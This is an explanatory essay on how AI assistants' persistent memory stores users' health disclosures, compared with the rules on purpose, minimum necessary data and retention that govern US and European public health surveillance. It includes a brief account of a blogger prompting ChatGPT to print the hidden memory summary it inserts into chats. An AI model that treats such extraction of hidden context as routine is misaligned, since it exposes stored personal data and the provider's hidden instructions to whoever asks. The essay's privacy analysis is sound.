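# Public health surveillance rules as a model for what AI assistants should remember and forget

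## How a chat assistant comes to hold health information

An AI assistant is a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Since 2024 all three have gained persistent memory, which carries information from one conversation into later ones. Much of what people tell them concerns health. Public health agencies also hold health information about identifiable people, under rules that limit what they may use it for, how much they may hold and how long they may keep it. Whether similar limits would suit an assistant depends a good deal on where its software stores what people type and what happens to that text afterwards.

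OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published in July, reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* gives the January figure as 230 million. Both figures are OpenAI's own counts of people who ask health questions, and a person can ask what a normal blood pressure is without disclosing anything. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) comes closer to measuring disclosure. It found personal health information in about a fifth of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

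Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* covers a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. Of these adults, 34 percent used chatbots for at least one health reason, and 18 percent used them to get information they were uncomfortable talking about. A few months earlier, KFF, a health policy research organization, found that 13 percent of the US public had uploaded test results, doctors' notes or similar material to an AI tool.

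### Six disclosures

Teresa, an invented user in the United States, relies on ChatGPT for many small everyday tasks. Over eight months of 2025, she tells it six things.

| Month | What Teresa typed | What she wanted |
|---|---|---|
| March | She is allergic to penicillin | Questions to ask before a tooth extraction |
| May | She had gonorrhea and has finished treatment | To know when sex is safe again |
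| June | She has taken sertraline, an antidepressant, for six years | To know whether it explains her poor sleep |
| August | She is nine weeks pregnant | A week of dinners |
| September | Her friend Paul has bowel cancer | Help wording a message to him |
| October | Her appointments are at the Alder Street clinic | An email moving one of them to a Friday |

Whether the assistant should still know each of the six details in October 2026 depends on the detail. The allergy is still true and could matter badly if she asks about antibiotics. The gonorrhea is gone, and although a midwife taking her history might want to know about it, it is unlikely to matter when she asks for help planning dinner. The sertraline matters for as long as she takes it, and she may have stopped without mentioning it. The pregnancy has ended, in a birth or otherwise, so a stored line reading "is pregnant" is now false.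 Paul never told ChatGPT anything himself. Anyone can look up what the clinic treats, so its name reveals more than it appears to.

Two of these facts have probably already reached a government database through public health surveillance, in which public agencies continuously collect and analyze health data to control disease. When an American laboratory finds gonorrhea, it reports the case to the health department, normally with the patient's name. The department uses the report to count cases and to check that the patient and her partners get treatment. Hospitals report cancers to a state registry, so Paul's cancer is probably recorded in one. The law requires these reports whether or not the patient agrees.

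Purpose limitation bars an agency from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one it stated when collecting the data. For example, a department that learned Teresa's name to treat an infection could not pass it to a landlord screening tenants. Under the minimum necessary rule, an agency may collect, use or pass on only the data a task needs, so a weekly count of gonorrhea cases should not include names. A retention schedule lists how long the agency keeps each type of record and what happens to it afterwards.

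### Where a disclosure goes

Teresa's words first enter the model's working context. A language model carries nothing over by itself from one reply to the next, so each time she sends a message, the software gives it a block of text containing the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and her new message. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a guide to how developers personalize AI systems, compares this short-term context to sticky notes, which are quick to read but not very durable. When she opens a new conversation, the block no longer includes the old one unless the software adds some of it back.

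OpenAI also saves the conversation itself. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an ordinary chat stays on the user's account until they delete it, even if they archive it. If Teresa uploads a photograph of a lab result, ChatGPT may save it to a separate library, where it remains after she deletes the chat.

The next kind of record is the saved memory, a single stored statement such as "is allergic to penicillin". The programmer Simon Willison described the mechanism in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), when OpenAI first tested it. The standing instructions tell the model that it has a tool called "bio". Whenever the model addresses a message to that tool, the software stores the text and shows it to the model again in future conversations. So the model writes the note, whether or not Teresa asked for one. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues,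 2026) examined 2,050 entries and found no user request behind 96 percent of them. It also found that 35 percent of participants had health information stored. A saved memory is a derived record, meaning that it is produced from the original disclosure and stored apart from it.

In memory synthesis, a background process goes through the user's conversations and writes a description of the person, which it keeps revising. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. Teresa can open a summary of the result, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". Even if the summary doesn't mention the gonorrhea, the system may still be able to use that information.

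An assistant may also keep a search index. Sampson and Bogen describe systems that store pieces of earlier conversations in a form the software can search by meaning. Typically the software turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. If Teresa asks about amoxicillin, a drug of the penicillin family, the search can find her March conversation even though the word "amoxicillin" doesn't appear in it. The index is another copy of what she typed, though a person can't read it by looking at it.

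Since July 2026, American users have been able to share health information with ChatGPT without typing it, by connecting Apple Health and their medical records. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before using these data. OpenAI had first tried a separate space for health, but among people with access, more than 70 percent of health-related conversations took place outside it, so the company made the connected data available in any conversation. This is convenient, as Teresa's August request for dinners shows, but it removes the obvious boundary for a purpose rule. OpenAI does not create memories directly from the connected records, though it can create them from health conversations. A chat in which Teresa discusses her sertraline prescription can therefore produce a memory, even though the prescription record alone cannot.

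The remaining copies serve the company or the courts more than the user. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on, but it exempts connected medical records and the conversations that use them.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", separate notes in which a specially trained model records earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or danger to others for use in later chats. The company describes them as narrowly scoped, kept for a limited time and used only where there is a serious safety concern. These limits on data, time and purpose are close to the public health formula, although OpenAI does not specify how many days the summaries are kept. In OpenAI's own tests, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.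 Turning memory off does not end this kind of use.

A company may have to keep chats for legal reasons after a user deletes them. In the lawsuit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve consumer chats, including deleted ones. That obligation ended on September 26, 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). In October 2025, the company was still securely storing a limited set of data from April to September. Teresa sent four of her six messages in those months.

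### How a stored item gets back into a prompt

Suppose that in October 2026 Teresa opens a new conversation and asks for ideas for a weekend away. Before the model produces a word, the software assembles its context, roughly from these pieces:

1. the company's standing instructions, with any custom instructions Teresa has written;
2. saved memories or material from the synthesized picture of her;
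3. passages from old chats, files or connected apps that a search has marked as relevant;
4. data from her medical records, if she has allowed it;
5. her question.

The model then processes all of this as one text, so a stored line about her allergy works in much the same way as a line she has just typed. Unlike training, this does not alter the model, because the memory is text kept outside it until the software pastes it in.

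In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) asked ChatGPT to print everything under certain headings, which revealed what the 2025 version of its memory added to a chat. The output included paragraphs on Willison's programming interests, cooking and fondness for pelicans, many with the months in which each subject had come up. It also gave the age of the account and the average length of a message. Drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, Willison concluded that ChatGPT inserted this summary at the start of every new chat.

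Willison uploaded a photograph of a dog and asked for a picture of the dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a sign for Half Moon Bay, the Californian town where he lives, because earlier chats had mentioned it. A place name on a sign does little harm, but the same mechanism would have given the model the note "is pregnant" when Teresa asked for restaurant ideas with a colleague looking over her shoulder.

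According to OpenAI, the current system is more selective. ChatGPT looks for personal context when that is likely to improve the response, instead of searching the history every time. OpenAI also says that remembered details, such as location and diet, can shape the queries ChatGPT sends to web search, so a stored detail may be shared beyond the user and the assistant.

### From saved notes to "dreaming"

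OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory with a small group in February 2024, launched it that April and extended it to free users in September. In the original announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the company promised to steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. On April 10, 2025, ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past chats, at first only for paying customers. Free users got a lighter version that June.

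The 2025 change introduced the first background synthesis, which OpenAI calls "dreaming". OpenAI released a much-revised version in June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*) and explained its reasons in *Dreaming*. The model wrote saved memories only during a conversation, and it depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. Later chats couldn't draw on anything it hadn't saved, and saved entries went out of date, so ChatGPT might recommend restaurants in Singapore to someone who had already flown home. The first version of dreaming partly made up for these problems but still needed the saved list. The new version works without the list and rewrites entries as time passes, so "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI also cut the computing power needed to serve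 free users to about a fifth, which made it practical to offer them the system.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports scores from OpenAI's tests. Correct recall of facts rose from 41.5 percent in 2024 to 67.9 percent in 2025 and 82.8 percent in 2026. On questions where the passage of time changes the right answer, the score rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent, which still leaves about one in four answers wrong. A pregnancy is also harder to update than a holiday. Once a holiday's dates have passed, the system can fairly safely change "is going" to "went", but the passing of a due date does not establish whether Teresa has a child.

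The tests reward carrying context forward, following preferences and staying current. As OpenAI describes them, none rewards leaving a fact unstored. OpenAI had also changed its language about health by the time of the new system. On its help page, it now tells users that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it, without mentioning any need to ask for it to be remembered. OpenAI is stricter in its healthcare product for hospitals, where the improved memory is off by default. It tells customers not to enter patient information when using the feature, because the contract that American health privacy law requires for handling such data does not cover the feature.

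### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Claude's earlier memory was a summary updated every 24 hours, which remains only on some Enterprise plans. iClarified's *Anthropic Unifies Claude Memory Across Chat and Cowork* (2026) reported its replacement on August 26, a system in which Claude writes a short file on each topic during the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, these files leave out health and other sensitive subjects unless the user turns them on. By default, then, Claude should not save any of Teresa's own conditions to memory.

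They would remain in her chats, though. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that paying users can have Claude search their old conversations, a feature that is on by default. If Teresa asked what she had once said about sertraline, Claude could look it up, even though the default keeps health information out of its memory.

Google's Gemini relies more on looking up information when the user asks a question. It stores statements that users ask it to keep, such as "I don't own a car" (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*), and draws on past chats by default (Android Central, *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*). Users can also choose to connect a larger source, their Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and search history, which Gemini then searches for whatever seems relevant to the request. Venkatachary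 (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, describes a "context packing" problem in which a person's emails and photos can exceed what the model can take in at once by orders of magnitude, so the software has to select and condense a small part of them.

Google says it wants Gemini to avoid proactive assumptions about health but still discuss it if the user asks. Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini can make mistakes in general. It may assume the user likes heavy metal because of concert tickets that were a present for a brother, or suggest an anniversary dinner after a divorce. With Teresa's inbox connected, Gemini could read an email from Paul about his chemotherapy and assume that she is the patient, or find an old confirmation of a prenatal appointment and assume that she is still pregnant.

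## What public health surveillance may collect, use and keep

Teresa told ChatGPT about her gonorrhea to get advice, but the health department learned of it from her laboratory, which state law required to report it. The department then had to follow rules about who could see the report and for what purpose. Such rules are strictest, and easiest to trace, for HIV. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US national public health agency, issued confidentiality guidelines for HIV surveillance in 1998. It had nothing as thorough for other sexually transmitted diseases, viral hepatitis or tuberculosis until its *Data Security and Confidentiality Guidelines* (2011) extended common standards to all of them.

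### One positive test

Daniel Harper, another invented patient, tests positive for HIV at a clinic in Atlanta. The clinic and the laboratory must report him to the health department by name. All 50 states require named reports, according to CDC's *National HIV Surveillance System (NHSS)* (2026), the agency's request to the White House budget office for permission to keep collecting the data.

A laboratory report usually doesn't contain everything the department needs, so staff may read Daniel's medical records, make telephone calls or search other local databases. They enter what they find on a long form. CDC's *Technical Guidance for HIV Surveillance Programs*, which contains the form's instructions, requires his full name, street address, telephone number, date of birth, sex, race and ethnicity. Staff add his Social Security number if it is available. They also record how he might have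 acquired the virus, with separate fields for sex with men, sex with women, injected drugs, transfusions, transplants and several kinds of partner.

Staff may answer some of these questions by inference. Under the instructions, rectal gonorrhea in a man's medical record counts as a strong sign that he has had sex with men. But staff may mark a risk factor "no" only if a record specifically rules it out. If they looked and found no answer, they mark "unknown", and if nobody looked, they leave the field blank.

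This is a lot of information to hold about one man, and much of it is intimate. It can still satisfy the minimum necessary rule, because a department trying to control a sexually transmitted virus needs to know how the virus is spreading, and a task that broad can justify a long form.

The department can use Daniel's name to check whether two reports concern the same man, and to contact him about treatment and about partners who may need a test. It gives him a state number, which it never reuses even if it later deletes the case. The department continues to receive laboratory results from his routine care. If they stop, it can take that as a sign that he has dropped out of care and try to bring him back. It also receives genetic sequences of the virus from drug-resistance tests, and closely related sequences in several patients can reveal a cluster of recent infections.

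Georgia sends encrypted case data to CDC about once a month. The software first removes names, street addresses and telephone numbers. It replaces the surname with a Soundex code, which keeps the first letter and turns the consonants after it into digits according to their sound. Harper and Harbour both become H616. CDC receives this code, the state number, the full date of birth and the demographic and clinical details. CDC needs a way to tell patients apart because two states may report the same person, and it removes such duplicates from the national count.

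CDC describes these records as de-identified, but anyone with a list of Atlanta residents and their birth dates could probably work out which of them had the code H616 and was born on a given day. CDC's *HIV Surveillance Confidentiality Security Statement and Data Access Packet* (2025) treats the records as confidential because they could identify people indirectly.

If Georgia sends a name by mistake, perhaps in a comments field, CDC staff must immediately delete either the name or the whole file, including every copy, and then report the incident. They may hold names deliberately only when a state or local health department invites them into an unusual investigation, such as one into an infection in someone who was taking preventive drugs. They also need a supervisor's approval and must keep paper records in a locked cabinet in a locked room. After a cluster investigation, they transfer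 the data to the state and local departments and delete them from CDC's computers.

The public gets only totals, such as the 38,850 HIV diagnoses CDC counted in the United States in 2023. CDC's agreements with health departments require it to suppress some small state and county figures, because a table showing a single case in a thinly populated county could identify the person diagnosed.

So the data lose identifying detail at each step, but the original record stays in Georgia with Daniel's name on it. *Public Health Surveillance Data*, by Bernstein and Sweeney of the CDC, explains that identifiable data normally remain where staff intervene, usually at the local or state level. For example, a local nurse might need to telephone Daniel, but a national statistician has no reason to.

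### Who else may use the record

CDC's *Data Sharing and Collection Principles and Standards* lists the agency's 2011 standards, which require a program to state its purpose, limit its data to the minimum necessary and use data without identifiers whenever possible. CDC intended the standards for every state and local program funded by its HIV, hepatitis, sexually transmitted disease and tuberculosis center, and it requires those programs to certify that they comply.

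A program may share identifiable data only with people who have a justifiable public health need, and a designated senior official must approve their access. A program that receives the data must protect them to the same standard as the program that sent them. If someone proposes using the data for a new purpose, the program must first assess the risks and benefits. It may release information only for purposes related to public health, "except where required by law".

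Suppose a county's tuberculosis program asks for a list of residents with HIV. It has a good case because HIV makes tuberculosis much more likely and much more dangerous. An employer would not have a good case for getting the same list. A university that wants to use federal money to interview people on the list needs approval from an ethics board and the informed consent of those it contacts.

These standards are less restrictive than the phrase "purpose limitation" might suggest. A new purpose requires a review, but it can be approved. The scope of the legal exception depends on what other laws a state has, and the hardest disputes over surveillance data concern this exception.

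A strict limit can also harm the people whose data it protects. CDC's earlier guidelines barred HIV programs from sharing data with programs that lacked equivalent safeguards. Some local health departments then found it harder to link patients to treatment and prevention services. In 2011, CDC responded mainly by asking the other programs to meet a common standard of protection, so that HIV programs could share data with them.

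Written standards don't guarantee good local practice either. The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE) is the professional association for epidemiologists in public health agencies. It wrote a guide to releasing summary statistics after discussions among its members confirmed anecdotal reports that many agencies had outdated release policies or no current ones.

Federal law imposes a tighter rule on the copy that CDC holds. Section 308(d) of the Public Health Service Act bars the agency from using identifiable information for any purpose other than the one it was supplied for, unless the person or institution consents. In its *Assurance of Confidentiality Statement* (2025), CDC applies this rule to HIV data and promises not to disclose identifying information to the public, to relatives, to anyone for commercial purposes, to parties in civil, criminal or administrative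 litigation, or to government agencies outside health. The protection continues after the patient's death. Only authorized people may see the data, and they must take confidentiality training and sign an agreement every year.

A litigant who wanted to prove that Daniel had HIV would therefore get nothing from CDC under this promise. But CDC's copy, which has the strongest of these protections, is also the least revealing, because it doesn't include his name. The health department in Georgia does have his name, and the protection of its record depends on state law, which varies by state.

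The clinic works under a different law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), whose privacy rule binds most American healthcare providers and health insurers. The rule requires only reasonable efforts to limit data to the minimum necessary, but this requirement covers requests for data as well as use and disclosure. Under HIPAA's public health exception, a clinic may give identifiable information, without the patient's authorization, to an agency legally authorized to collect it to prevent or control disease.

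HIPAA's minimum necessary provision doesn't apply when another law compels a report, as with HIV, and the clinic sends what that law requires. The provision does apply when an agency asks for information that the clinic may disclose but doesn't have to, but the clinic can ordinarily rely on the agency's statement that it is asking for the minimum. In practice, public authorities largely decide how much is necessary. HIPAA doesn't usually govern what a health department does next with its surveillance data, so CDC's standards and state law are especially important.

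Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the collection, use and retention of personal data. Data must be collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and the time limit applies only to data in a form that identifies people. Article 9 prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Another exception, Article 9(2)(i), covers processing that is necessary for reasons of public interest in public health, such as protection against serious cross-border threats. An agency that relies on this exception needs a basis in EU or national law, and that law must include specific safeguards, professional secrecy in particular.

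Article 5 treats research, statistics and archiving in the public interest as compatible with the original purpose and allows organizations to keep data longer for these uses. Under Article 89, organizations must have safeguards to ensure they use no more data than they need, which may include replacing names with codes. They must also do the work without identifying anyone if they can. A European agency could therefore keep coded case records for decades and still comply with the rule against keeping identifiable data longer than necessary.

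### Retention schedules

Archives law generally requires government bodies to follow a schedule, approved by an archivist or a similar authority, when they destroy records. The American retention periods in the table come from Georgia Archives' *State Agency Specific Retention Schedules* and, for Oregon's counties, from the Oregon Administrative Rules' *OAR 166-150-0065 County Health* as it stood in May 2025. The Australian ones come from the *Disposal Schedule for Public Health Services Records* (2020) of Tasmania's Office of the State Archivist and from the New South Wales Government's *Epidemiology and surveillance*. The entries for Blackpool, a town in north-west England, come from Blackpool Council's *Public health retention schedule*.

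| Place | Record | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | HIV testing form, negative result | 1 year |
| Georgia | HIV testing form, positive result | 7 years |
| Georgia | Inactive county case file for syphilis or tuberculosis | 21 years |
| Georgia | Case report of a notifiable disease | Permanent |
| Oregon counties | First report of a communicable disease | At least 1 year |
| Oregon counties | HIV test record | At least 2 years |
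| Oregon counties | Communicable disease investigation form | At least 5 years |
| Oregon counties | Active tuberculosis case, date of death unknown | At least 70 years after last service |
| Tasmania | Copy of a disease notification | At least 1 year after action ends |
| Tasmania | Detailed case file, unless the patient died of the disease | At least 10 years after use ends, or until the patient is 28 if that is later |
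| Tasmania | Summary record of a case | At least 100 years from the patient's birth |
| New South Wales | Completed returns and questionnaires | Until no longer needed |
| New South Wales | Data set compiled for analysis | At least 10 years, then review |
| New South Wales | Published findings | Permanent, in the state archives |
| Blackpool | Notification of a drug-related death or suicide | 6 years |
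| Blackpool | Emergency department data on assaults | Indefinite |
| Blackpool | Child measurement data | None given |

Georgia keeps the forms that document HIV testing for one year after a negative result and seven years after a positive one. Daniel's positive result also produces a case report, and Georgia keeps notifiable disease reports permanently. CDC notes that health departments hold HIV case information, with names, in their electronic systems indefinitely. Destroying Daniel's testing form after seven years therefore won't remove him from the register, which makes the two retention periods a weaker example of keeping data in proportion to need than they first appear. A negative result produces no case report, so only the one-year period applies.

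Teresa's records would be split the same way if she lived in Georgia, where the state keeps laboratory reports of gonorrhea cultures for two years and case reports permanently.

In Tasmania, staff may destroy their copy of a notification a year after dealing with it because they have already transferred its contents to a case record. They can destroy the detailed case file next, but may keep the summary, a derived record, for most of a century longer than either. Some diseases provide a plausible medical reason to keep records this long. Tuberculosis can lie dormant for decades and then return, and some blood tests for syphilis stay positive for life, so a doctor may need an old record to tell a past infection from a new one.

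Many of the retention periods are also minimums. Tasmanian agencies may keep a temporary record for as long as they wish after its period expires, provided they keep looking after it properly. They must record any destruction in a register. Oregon's minimum for HIV tests was two years, but under its *HIV and Hepatitis C Community Programs Retention Schedule (DOH17)*, Multnomah County keeps results from its outreach services for 20 years if they are positive and ten if they are negative. The state filed notice of changes to its county schedules in July 2025, according to the Oregon Administrative Rules (2025). A schedule of this kind prevents an agency from destroying evidence too early but does much less to stop it from keeping personal information too long.

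Some entries in Blackpool's schedule set no usable limit. The council holds record-level data from the national program that measures schoolchildren's height and weight, and the entry reads "Held for research purposes. Disposed of when required." Nobody could tell from this whether the council had kept a child's record too long. The schedule is much more specific about the panel that reviews children's deaths, whose case records the council disposes of after each meeting.

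CDC follows its own retention schedules but may keep HIV records longer if a program needs them. It won't send the records to the National Archives for permanent storage unless it can create a version fit for public use. CDC still lists analysis as ongoing for an interview project that stopped collecting data in June 2004.

The time limit is therefore the weakest of the three. Health agencies limit how long they keep forms, copies and working files, but they often keep the central record of a case for a lifetime or longer. During that time, patients depend on the limits on use and access to protect them.

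### Whalen v. Roe

One American surveillance database did have a firm destruction date, and a challenge to it reached the Supreme Court. In 1972, New York passed a law to stop people from diverting dangerous prescription drugs, including opiates, methadone and amphetamines, to illegal use. Doctors had to write each prescription on an official form with three copies. The doctor kept one, the pharmacist another, and the third went to the state health department with the patient's name, address and age. About 100,000 forms arrived in Albany every month. Staff copied the information onto magnetic tape and stored the forms in a vault, and they had to destroy the forms after five years.

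A group of patients and doctors sued, arguing that the law invaded two privacy interests: keeping personal matters from others and making important decisions independently. They showed that some patients had avoided drugs they needed because they feared the list would label them as addicts. A lower court agreed with them, noting that the state had not proved it needed the names. In the first 20 months, investigators had used the data in only two cases involving particular patients.

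The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Whalen v. Roe* (1977). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a state may try a reasonable response to a problem without first proving that every part of it is necessary. Patients already had to reveal unwelcome facts to doctors, hospitals, insurers and public health agencies, and the Court saw no meaningful difference in disclosure to a few state employees. The Court accepted that the law had discouraged some patients. But with 100,000 prescriptions a month, it couldn't conclude that New York had deprived the public of the drugs.

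This reasoning relied heavily on the safeguards. New York kept the forms behind a locked fence with an alarm, ran the computer offline when the tapes were in use, and could imprison anyone who disclosed a patient's identity. Stevens wrote that a government's right to collect such data usually comes with a duty to avoid unwarranted disclosure, and that in some circumstances this duty "arguably has its roots in the Constitution." The Court declined to decide how it would rule on a system without comparable security. Justice William Brennan, who agreed with the result, warned that computers made stored information much easier to abuse and that courts might one day have to curb the technology.

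*Whalen* therefore supports compulsory collection with safeguards, but the Court did not require states to destroy their records after five years or any other period. It also did not adopt a minimum necessary test, and it reversed the lower court, which had ruled for the patients on that point.

### Collecting without consent

Daniel has no say in whether Georgia records his infection. The main argument for this is that a count with gaps can mislead. People with the most to fear from disclosure would refuse most often, so the department couldn't adjust its totals as it could if refusals were spread evenly across the state. A cluster of infections among those who refused could grow for months before anyone noticed. Their refusal would also put other people at risk, unlike most decisions about one's own medical information.

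This second point applies to HIV but not to every reportable disease. Teresa's friend Paul has bowel cancer, which he can't pass on to anyone. A cancer registry that records him without asking has to justify it by the value of complete data for measuring survival, planning services and spotting unusual local rates. Those benefits are real, but they are a weaker reason to override a refusal than stopping an infection.

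The World Health Organization (WHO) accepts both kinds of surveillance in its *Guidelines on Ethical Issues in Public Health Surveillance* (2017), a set of 17 guidelines for governments and agencies. Guideline 11 allows agencies to collect names in certain circumstances. Under guideline 12, individuals have an obligation to contribute when surveillance requires reliable, valid and complete data and relevant protections are in place. In those cases, informed consent is not ethically required. People would have no obligation under this guideline to contribute data to an agency that could do its work with a sample of volunteers or that couldn't keep its records secure.

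American practice also depends on a distinction between surveillance and research. CDC's *Project Determination* (2025) describes the national HIV system as non-research surveillance, which exempts it from the federal rules on ethics review and informed consent for research. Much of the work looks the same, since epidemiologists analyze records and publish their findings in both. The two differ mainly in purpose, so a change of purpose can make consent necessary again.

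Because the patient never agreed to the collection, the agency has less freedom in how it later uses the data. Bernstein and Sweeney argue that even where the law permits another use of surveillance data, an agency should consider it carefully and be able to justify it ethically. Daniel signed no consent form, so he had no chance to read what the data were for. Only the purpose the department stated makes it legitimate for the department to hold his name.

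The WHO similarly says that agencies should identify and disclose the risks of surveillance before it begins, watch for harm, secure identifiable data and communicate the results to those who need them. Under Guideline 17, they should not share identifiable data with bodies likely to use them against individuals or for purposes unrelated to public health. The GDPR limits a person's right to have data erased where an agency needs them for public health, but it requires the law that permits the collection to contain safeguards.

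Agencies also have a duty to the public to use the data they collect. CDC measures the value of surveillance by its effect on public health action, so a department that collected names and protected them perfectly but never used them would still be failing the people on its list. One of CDC's guiding principles requires programs to share summary data promptly.

Federal programs use HIV case counts to distribute money for treatment and housing, and health departments use the named records to find patients who have stopped receiving care. In the United States, new mother-to-child infections fell from a high of 2,500 in 1992 to fewer than 30 in 2023. Drugs and prenatal testing caused most of this decline, but without the reports nobody could have measured it or found the pregnancies where prevention had failed.

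Patients have a little control before they seek treatment. Oregon's rules describe anonymous HIV testing programs, which record a client number and basic demographic details but no name. Someone who is afraid of being listed on the register can learn their result there first. Once they see a doctor for treatment, the ordinary reporting laws apply.

When CDC invited public comment on the HIV system in September 2025, all 82 relevant replies supported continuing it. The commenters were self-selected, but they included people living with HIV, one of whom called the system "a lifeline for people like me". Supporting organizations also asked CDC to protect confidentiality strictly and to use the data only for the public health purposes it had stated.

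## The case for giving assistants the same rules

Daniel could not keep his name off Georgia's register, and the limits on what officials may do with it partly make up for that. Teresa chose to tell ChatGPT that she had gonorrhea, but that doesn't mean she needs less protection than he does. She shared the information only to find out when sex would be safe again, and after she had her answer she had little more say than Daniel in what happened to it.

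Privacy researchers, lawyers and regulators have argued for applying parts of the rules of public health surveillance to AI assistants, and the parts fit together fairly well. Nobody appears to have argued in print for copying the rules as a whole. People tell an assistant about their health to get help with a task, and they can't predict what else the company will do with what they said. If so, limits that apply before the software stores anything should protect them better than a delete button they have to find afterward.

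### Telling an assistant something for one task

Teresa couldn't have solved the problem by saying less, because no assistant can say when sex is safe after an infection without knowing which infection. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 179 incidents from 146 American users who had told an AI system something and later wanted it forgotten. Many had shared the information because they needed advice about a relationship, their mental or sexual health, or a legal problem. Others had said more than they meant to while upset, short of sleep or drunk. The study recruited only people with such an experience, so it doesn't show how common the experience is. But it does show that a person can want an answer based on a fact without wanting the assistant to keep the fact.

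To foresee the later uses, Teresa would have had to predict products that didn't exist yet. She typed her question in May 2025, about a year before OpenAI released the current version of dreaming.

Companies also find new commercial uses for the data they hold. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the content and advertisements they see, although it said it would not target advertisements using conversations about health. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, and the Center for Digital Democracy noted in a joint letter about the plans how much Meta's advertising already depended on AI systems. According to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026), Meta, Google and OpenAI are all exploring ways to advertise in their chatbots. LfD Niedersachsen (2026), the data protection commissioner of Lower Saxony in Germany, has warned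 of the privacy risks of personalized advertising in chatbots. If Teresa saw an advertisement for infant formula because she had once asked for a week of dinners, the company would be using her pregnancy for something she had no reason to expect.

### Rules in advance or cleaning up later

Xu and colleagues also built a prototype, FENCE, to compare the two approaches. When users set it up, they choose which of 15 categories of information to protect, including health, sexual and reproductive matters, and family and other close relations. All 15 are protected by default. When a message falls into a protected category, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours, unless the user chooses a longer period or lifts the protection.

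Fifteen people tried FENCE and a conventional version, which could save information first and let users remove it later. Each received a fictional scenario based on something they had once wanted an AI to forget. In the conventional version, only three of the 15 found the memory settings without help. Seven asked the chatbot to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation, which in a commercial assistant can leave a saved memory in place.

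Participants' median score for trust rose from 3 with the conventional version to 4 with FENCE, and their median score for understanding the system's memory rose from 3.5 to 4.5. They didn't report significantly less mental effort. These are small numbers from hour-long sessions, and they measure what people thought of the two systems, not whether either one protected anybody over months of use. Participants' behavior in the conventional version is better evidence. They knew they were supposed to protect the information, but most didn't find the control for doing it. But the researchers had built that version too, so its settings may have been harder or easier to find than ChatGPT's.

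Users who find an assistant's memory settings may still not be able to rely on them. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the guide to personalization described earlier, found in July 2025 that these settings can behave unpredictably, even when companies say users can delete memories at any time.

FENCE also doesn't address a large part of the problem. Xu and colleagues designed it for risks within the user's own account, such as a partner reading old chats or the assistant raising a subject at the wrong moment, and set aside training, access by company staff and security breaches. A user can't restrict any of these by choosing categories in an app unless the company also restricts itself.

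### Calls for limits on providers

In a 2026 MIT Technology Review article, Bogen and Ruchika Joshi of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, asked AI developers to adopt purpose limits and strong defaults so that users wouldn't be mainly responsible for protecting their own privacy. Bogen later told Axios that without robust protections, "the incentive to monetize that knowledge will be hard to resist." Xu and colleagues also want shared policies on what AI should not remember.

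European data protection authorities apply rules they already enforce to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's authority, the AEPD, recommends separate compartments for memory and strict retention periods. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* summarizes the AEPD's position as a call for clear rules on what an agent may store, why and for how long. An organization that keeps a lot of data "just in case" may break the rules on purpose limitation and data minimization. The guide is for organizations that use agents in their work and excludes agents in the home, so its reasoning fits Teresa's case better than its scope does. The British regulator, the ICO, applies the same two principles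 to agents in *Data protection and privacy risks*.

The Council of Europe, a body of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has been drafting guidelines under its data protection treaty, Convention 108+. Its *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (May 2026) identifies persistent profiling through memory as a risk and criticizes weak user controls over secondary use. Under the draft, a risk assessment may lead to the conclusion that a company shouldn't begin a use at all, however many safeguards it adds. Rijo (2026), in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, reports that an August revision lists keeping conversation history indefinitely as a risk. The guidelines, which the committee planned to adopt in November, interpret the treaty and add no obligations to it.

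### The rules as a working design

A health department applies its rules through forms, supervisors and locked rooms. An assistant would have to apply most of them in software.

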